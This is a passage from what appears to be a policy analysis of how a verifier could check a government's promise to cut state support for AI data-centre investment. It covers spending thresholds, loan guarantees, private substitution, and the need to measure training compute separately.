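In the United States, private spending is so high that few subsidies would be large enough to matter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. With an illustrative threshold of 5% of that yearly spending, a verifier could ignore support below about $36 billion a year. The data-centre exemptions in Virginia and Ohio together cost about $4 billion a year. The 35% tax credit that OpenAI requested would pass the threshold once companies claimed it on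 a little over $100 billion of investment in a year. A verifier could hardly miss such a credit, because it would need a public law.

The reply is weaker where private money is scarcer. If a country's developers invested $50 billion a year (an invented figure), $10 billion of hidden support would equal a fifth of that, but less than 1.5% of the four American companies' spending. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The four American companies account for about three-quarters of that, and Oracle and four Chinese companies account for the rest. The threshold should therefore depend on spending in the country that made the promise. Even then it may be too high for a small developer, because most of this spending goes to general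 cloud services and running finished models.

A threshold based only on subsidy value could also miss a guarantee. In the earlier example, a guarantee on an $8 billion loan was worth $160 million a year, a tiny amount by these standards. But if lenders would have refused the loan without it, the guarantee made an $8 billion data centre possible. The parties should therefore set a second threshold for the amount of lending the government makes possible.

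Guarantees would matter most if private investors lost confidence. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. A government guarantee that makes little difference now could keep construction going after such a cut, so the parties should review the thresholds every year.

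The weaker methods would fail even this easier test. A 20% error in estimating construction costs on about $730 billion of spending would be $146 billion, about four times the $36 billion threshold. The verifier would still need contracts and accounts to find support large enough to matter.

### What a confirmed cut would establish

A confirmed cut would show that a government was giving its developers less help. Taxpayers might care about that for its own sake, and a rival might see it as a sign of good faith. But the cut wouldn't show that frontier training had slowed, because private money can replace public money.

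Private spending is growing fast enough to hide the effect of a large cut in state support. The five companies that PYMNTS Intelligence studied spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. If they had lost $10 billion a quarter in public money over that year and replaced none of it, their combined spending would still have more than doubled.

Companies have also found private sources for the kinds of help governments give. OpenAI withdrew its suggestion of a federal guarantee in November 2025, and nine months later Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities backed by Nvidia and two other chipmakers, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. A government might cut support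 because developers no longer need it, as often happens when an industry matures.

A cut in state support could slow the growth of training compute even if compute keeps growing. If compute would have grown by 80% with support and grew by 60% without it, the cut had an effect. But nobody can observe the 80%, so the verifier would have to estimate it, perhaps by comparing developers that lost support with similar ones that never had any. The leading developers are too few and too different for that estimate to be precise.

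Someone worried about the speed of frontier AI therefore needs to measure compute separately, and satellite images and chip counts are better suited to that. If State A's support falls by half while its developers double their compute, the verifier should report that State A kept its promise and that training capacity still grew.
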